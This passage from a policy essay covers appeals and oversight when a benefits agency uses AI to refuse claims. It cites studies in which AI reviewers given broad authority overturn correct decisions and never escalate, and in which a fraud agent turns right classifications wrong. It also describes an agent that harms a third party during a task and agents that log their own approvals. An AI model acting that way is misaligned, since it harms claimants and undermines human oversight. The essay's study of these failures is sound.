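Suppose 1,500 of the agency's 20,000 monthly refusals rely on a job record more than six months old, and 300 of those (20%) are wrong. A random sample of 50 of these refusals will contain at least six wrong ones about 95% of the time. At the agency's ordinary error rate of 5%, a sample of 50 would contain that many only about 4% of the time. Six wrong refusals in 50 is therefore a reasonable trigger for stopping, and the check takes 25 hours of work.

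Some triggers shouldn't have to wait for appeals:

- A supplier changes its model or its data without notice. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a legal version for government agencies, in which an update that amounts to changing the rule requires a new public process.
- A supplier doesn't produce the records behind a disputed decision in time.
- The queue for reconsideration grows so long that reviewers can't meet the 30 days.
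- Caseworkers miss most of the errors that the agency plants to test them.

The director of claims can choose to switch off only part of the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in software security, treats reversibility as the most important factor in deciding how much a machine may do alone. A wrong approval costs the agency money, some of which it may recover, but a wrong refusal can lead to someone losing their home. The software could continue to approve claims while caseworkers decide the 1,500 doubtful refusals by hand. At ten minutes each, that is 250 hours a month, or the work of about two caseworkers, compared with two dozen for all 20,000.

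Ghanem argues that the person with the power to stop the system should be independent of the team that runs it, and that the organisation should hold drills and time how long a stop takes. Software can watch for the triggers, but a person has to own the thresholds. If the director does nothing, the agency should suspend the system by default after one working day, and keeping it running should require a signed reason.

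### Finding and reopening the other cases

The contract manager now asks the scoring firm which record it used and where the record came from, and tells the broker that the job has ended. The agency needs contract terms that require both firms to respond. The applicant is already receiving money, so a slow reply harms only people whose cases are still open. In those cases, the reviewer should disregard any record that the supplier hasn't produced.

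Meanwhile an analyst searches for every refusal in the past year that relied on a job record more than six months old. At 1,500 a month there would be 18,000, of which 3,600 are wrong. Rechecking them at ten minutes each takes 3,000 hours, so the agency would need about 11 people to finish in 60 days. It could reduce that work by first comparing the whole list with tax records. The reviewers then pay everyone who was entitled to the money, backdated to their original claims, without waiting for complaints. Anyone they refuse again can go to the tribunal.

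Correcting the old cases also matters for future ones if the software uses them to decide new requests. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) examines language models that are given similar past decisions before deciding a new request. In one example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved a request in three of six attempts when given no past cases. It approved none of six when given three similar cases marked as refused, and all six when the same three cases were marked as approved. If the benefits agency's language model worked this way, 3,600 wrong refusals left in the files could lead to more wrong refusals. The agency should keep the old results for auditors but make sure the software retrieves only the corrected ones.

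### How wide the reviewer's authority should be

A reviewer who can change any decision can also spoil a correct one. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured how often AI reviewers do this. In each task, the proposal was one of seven options. The best option was the one that did the most good overall among those that satisfied a fixed rule, such as protecting one group from a bad outcome. Ali gave the reviewers 96 proposals that were already the best option, 96 that broke the rule, and 96 that obeyed the rule but could be improved.

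Ali compared two ways of treating the same reviews. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always became the decision. Under an "evidence gate", it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the rule and that the replacement didn't.

With broad authority, each of the two models tested made 85 of the 96 best proposals worse. The evidence gate left all 96 intact and blocked no successful repair of a proposal that broke the rule. It did block improvements to proposals that obeyed the rule but could be better, two from one model and six from the other. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects within a budget, the gate blocked far more improvements, 49 from one model and 84 from the other, out of 96.

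Some of this follows from the definition of the gate, which can't alter a decision that obeys the rule. The experiment also used artificial tasks and tested only two small models (Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B), not human officials. Unlike these reviewers, a caseworker has evidence that the first decision-maker never saw. Larger models might also do better.

Ali also gave the reviewers an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate it. One model kept all 48 of the best proposals, but also kept 19 of 48 rule-breaking ones. The other replaced all 48 of the best. Neither escalated anything. If people behave even slightly like this, an escalation path shouldn't depend on reviewers choosing to escalate.

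*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found a similar problem when an AI agent investigated 60 possible frauds that a simpler model had already classified. The agent changed eight classifications, two from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, so correct answers fell from 43 to 39. Sending a case to a human whenever the agent contradicted a confident classification would have caught two of the agent's errors, but the researchers devised that rule after seeing the results.

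How much authority is safe depends on how many of the decisions are already right. Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers correct 60% of the wrong refusals they see, but also mistakenly reverse 5% of the right ones. If they check all 20,000 refusals, they correct 600 and make 950 new mistakes. If they see only the 195 refusals that people appealed in the earlier example, of which 100 are wrong, they correct 60 and make about five new mistakes. (Ali's results depend on this too. For the public projects, the gate was better than broad authority only if more than 46% of the rule-abiding proposals were already the best for one model, or 68% for the other.)

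So a caseworker who routinely checks refusals before the letters go out should need specific evidence to reverse one, such as a document that contradicts a record. A reviewer who hears an appeal should have wider authority, including over cases that the rules didn't foresee. If the reviewer needed the same kind of evidence, they couldn't help the person whose sister lent the rent money, because the deposits exist and the written rule counts them as income. For exceptions like that, the agency could ask for a second reviewer's agreement. Ali suggests a similar mixture, with narrow authority to act alone and another decision-maker for everything else, but didn't test it.

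### Detecting a reviewer without power

An agency can adopt all of these rules and still employ reviewers who never change a decision. Ghanem proposes measures that would expose this, but the framework is conceptual and includes no new experiment.

The agency could plant errors by adding 50 invented applications to the queue each month, each with a dismissal letter that contradicts the job record. If reviewers catch ten of the 50, their true catch rate for this kind of mistake is probably between 10% and 34%. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert.

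The agency should also compare the override rate with the audited error rate, separately for each known fault. If 20% of refusals based on old job records are wrong and reviewers reverse only 2% of all such refusals, they are missing at least nine in ten of the errors, even if their overall override rate looks acceptable.

Average times can also mislead. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) counted the investigative steps in 27 appeals at an online retail platform. Successful appeals took 4.9 steps on average, and the others took 2.0. If each step takes five minutes, a ten-minute limit is typically enough to confirm a refusal but not to reverse one. The sample is small, but the benefits agency could easily check whether its own reversals take longer than its time target allows.

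The last measure is the number of blocked reversals. After a reviewer decides to approve a claim, a supervisor may overrule the decision, the software may have no code for the reason, or the payment may never go out. The agency can count these cases only if it records the reviewer's conclusion before anyone else intervenes. A reviewer may also hold back because approving claims would hurt their career. American disability plans can't base the hiring, pay or promotion of claims staff on how likely they are to support refusals, according to the benefits association IFEBP. The newer laws on automated decisions have no similar rule, and the UnitedHealth families' allegations suggest that they should.

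Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard format for recording what a human changed. Each record contains the original output, the exact edits, the final version, the reviewer, the reason, the relevant policies and the time. An optional field shows whether the reviewer only improved the decision's wording or changed the decision itself. With this field, the agency can tell whether its caseworkers mostly soften the wording of letters, which means the language model needs work, or mostly turn refusals into approvals, which means the score needs work.

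The format is a draft from a company, Brightbeam AI, with working software but no evidence yet that it improves oversight. The example rules from Shahid and colleagues let a system work with less review if, among other conditions, its override rate is low. An agency whose reviewers have no power would easily meet that condition, so the rules should also require reviewers to do well at catching planted errors.

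### People affected by AI agents

The path described so far is for people who have received a decision. But AI agents carry out tasks, which can affect people who didn't request them. Suppose the benefits agency's agent updates the applicant's address and in the process merges the applicant's household with a sister's, which reduces the sister's own benefit. She gets no refusal letter and has no reason to think that a machine working on someone else's claim caused the cut.

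*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of them, but only one clearly described a way to challenge what an agent had done, and it was about designing contestable AI in general. One person did most of the classification. Forty-six of the documents were research papers, whose authors had little reason to describe a complaints process, so the study doesn't show how many products lack one.

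Shi and DiFranzo recommend that every consequential action have a reference number, and that affected people be able to learn which action involved them, on whose authority it was taken, who is responsible and how to correct it. The sister shouldn't need access to the agency's software or her sibling's file to find this out. Finding everyone affected will sometimes be hard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a single agent may send emails, publish posts and change other people's accounts, and that notifying everyone affected is a considerable engineering problem. The benefits agency could start with actions that change anybody's money or records, and let the appeals desk accept complaints from people who aren't applicants.

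The desk would also need a trustworthy record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents often record their own approvals and may leave no trace outside their own logs. If the agent's log shows that a caseworker approved the merger of the two households, the agency should be able to check this against a record the agent can't write to.

### Cost, delay and strategic appeals

Procedures that each seem reasonable can together become too burdensome to sustain. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* calls this accumulated burden a "scrutability tax". The US government recently took three years to change one number in its standard for fine-particle pollution, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. Ten steps with ten records could burden a benefits office in a similar way.

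Most cases would use only the first four steps, and the later steps would run once for each fault rather than once for each person. But the path won't pay for itself. Fixing the problem with old job records might spare the agency 30 appeals a month, or 15 hours of work, but the agency would then have to pay 300 more people. At present, the applicants who are wrongly refused bear that cost.

The objection about delay is more serious. An agency with too few reviewers could miss its deadlines on purpose and leave the tribunal to do its work. One answer is to charge the agency more than the cost of an ordinary review for each case that goes to the tribunal because of a missed deadline. The charge would have to come out of the budget of the department that missed the deadline, or its managers would have little reason to care. Approving every late claim automatically would also prevent deliberate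 delay, but it is a worse answer because it would pay many people who aren't entitled, and applicants would learn to appeal when the office is busy.

Some people will appeal without a good case, especially if the freeze keeps their payments going. American experience with health insurance appeals suggests that this is manageable. According to KFF, the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the success rate stayed above 80%, so the extra appeals can't have been mostly hopeless. KFF also found that in 2025 people won 47% of their appeals in privately managed Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. A pointless appeal over medical treatment gains the patient little, though, so a benefit that continues during the appeal might attract more weak appeals. The agency could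 limit the freeze to a person's first appeal on the same facts.

Institutions also behave strategically and may concede a single case to protect the system. Under this escalation path, a concession before the hearing counts as a reversal. The reviewer has to record its cause, and three reversals with the same cause in a month trigger the check of 50 refusals.
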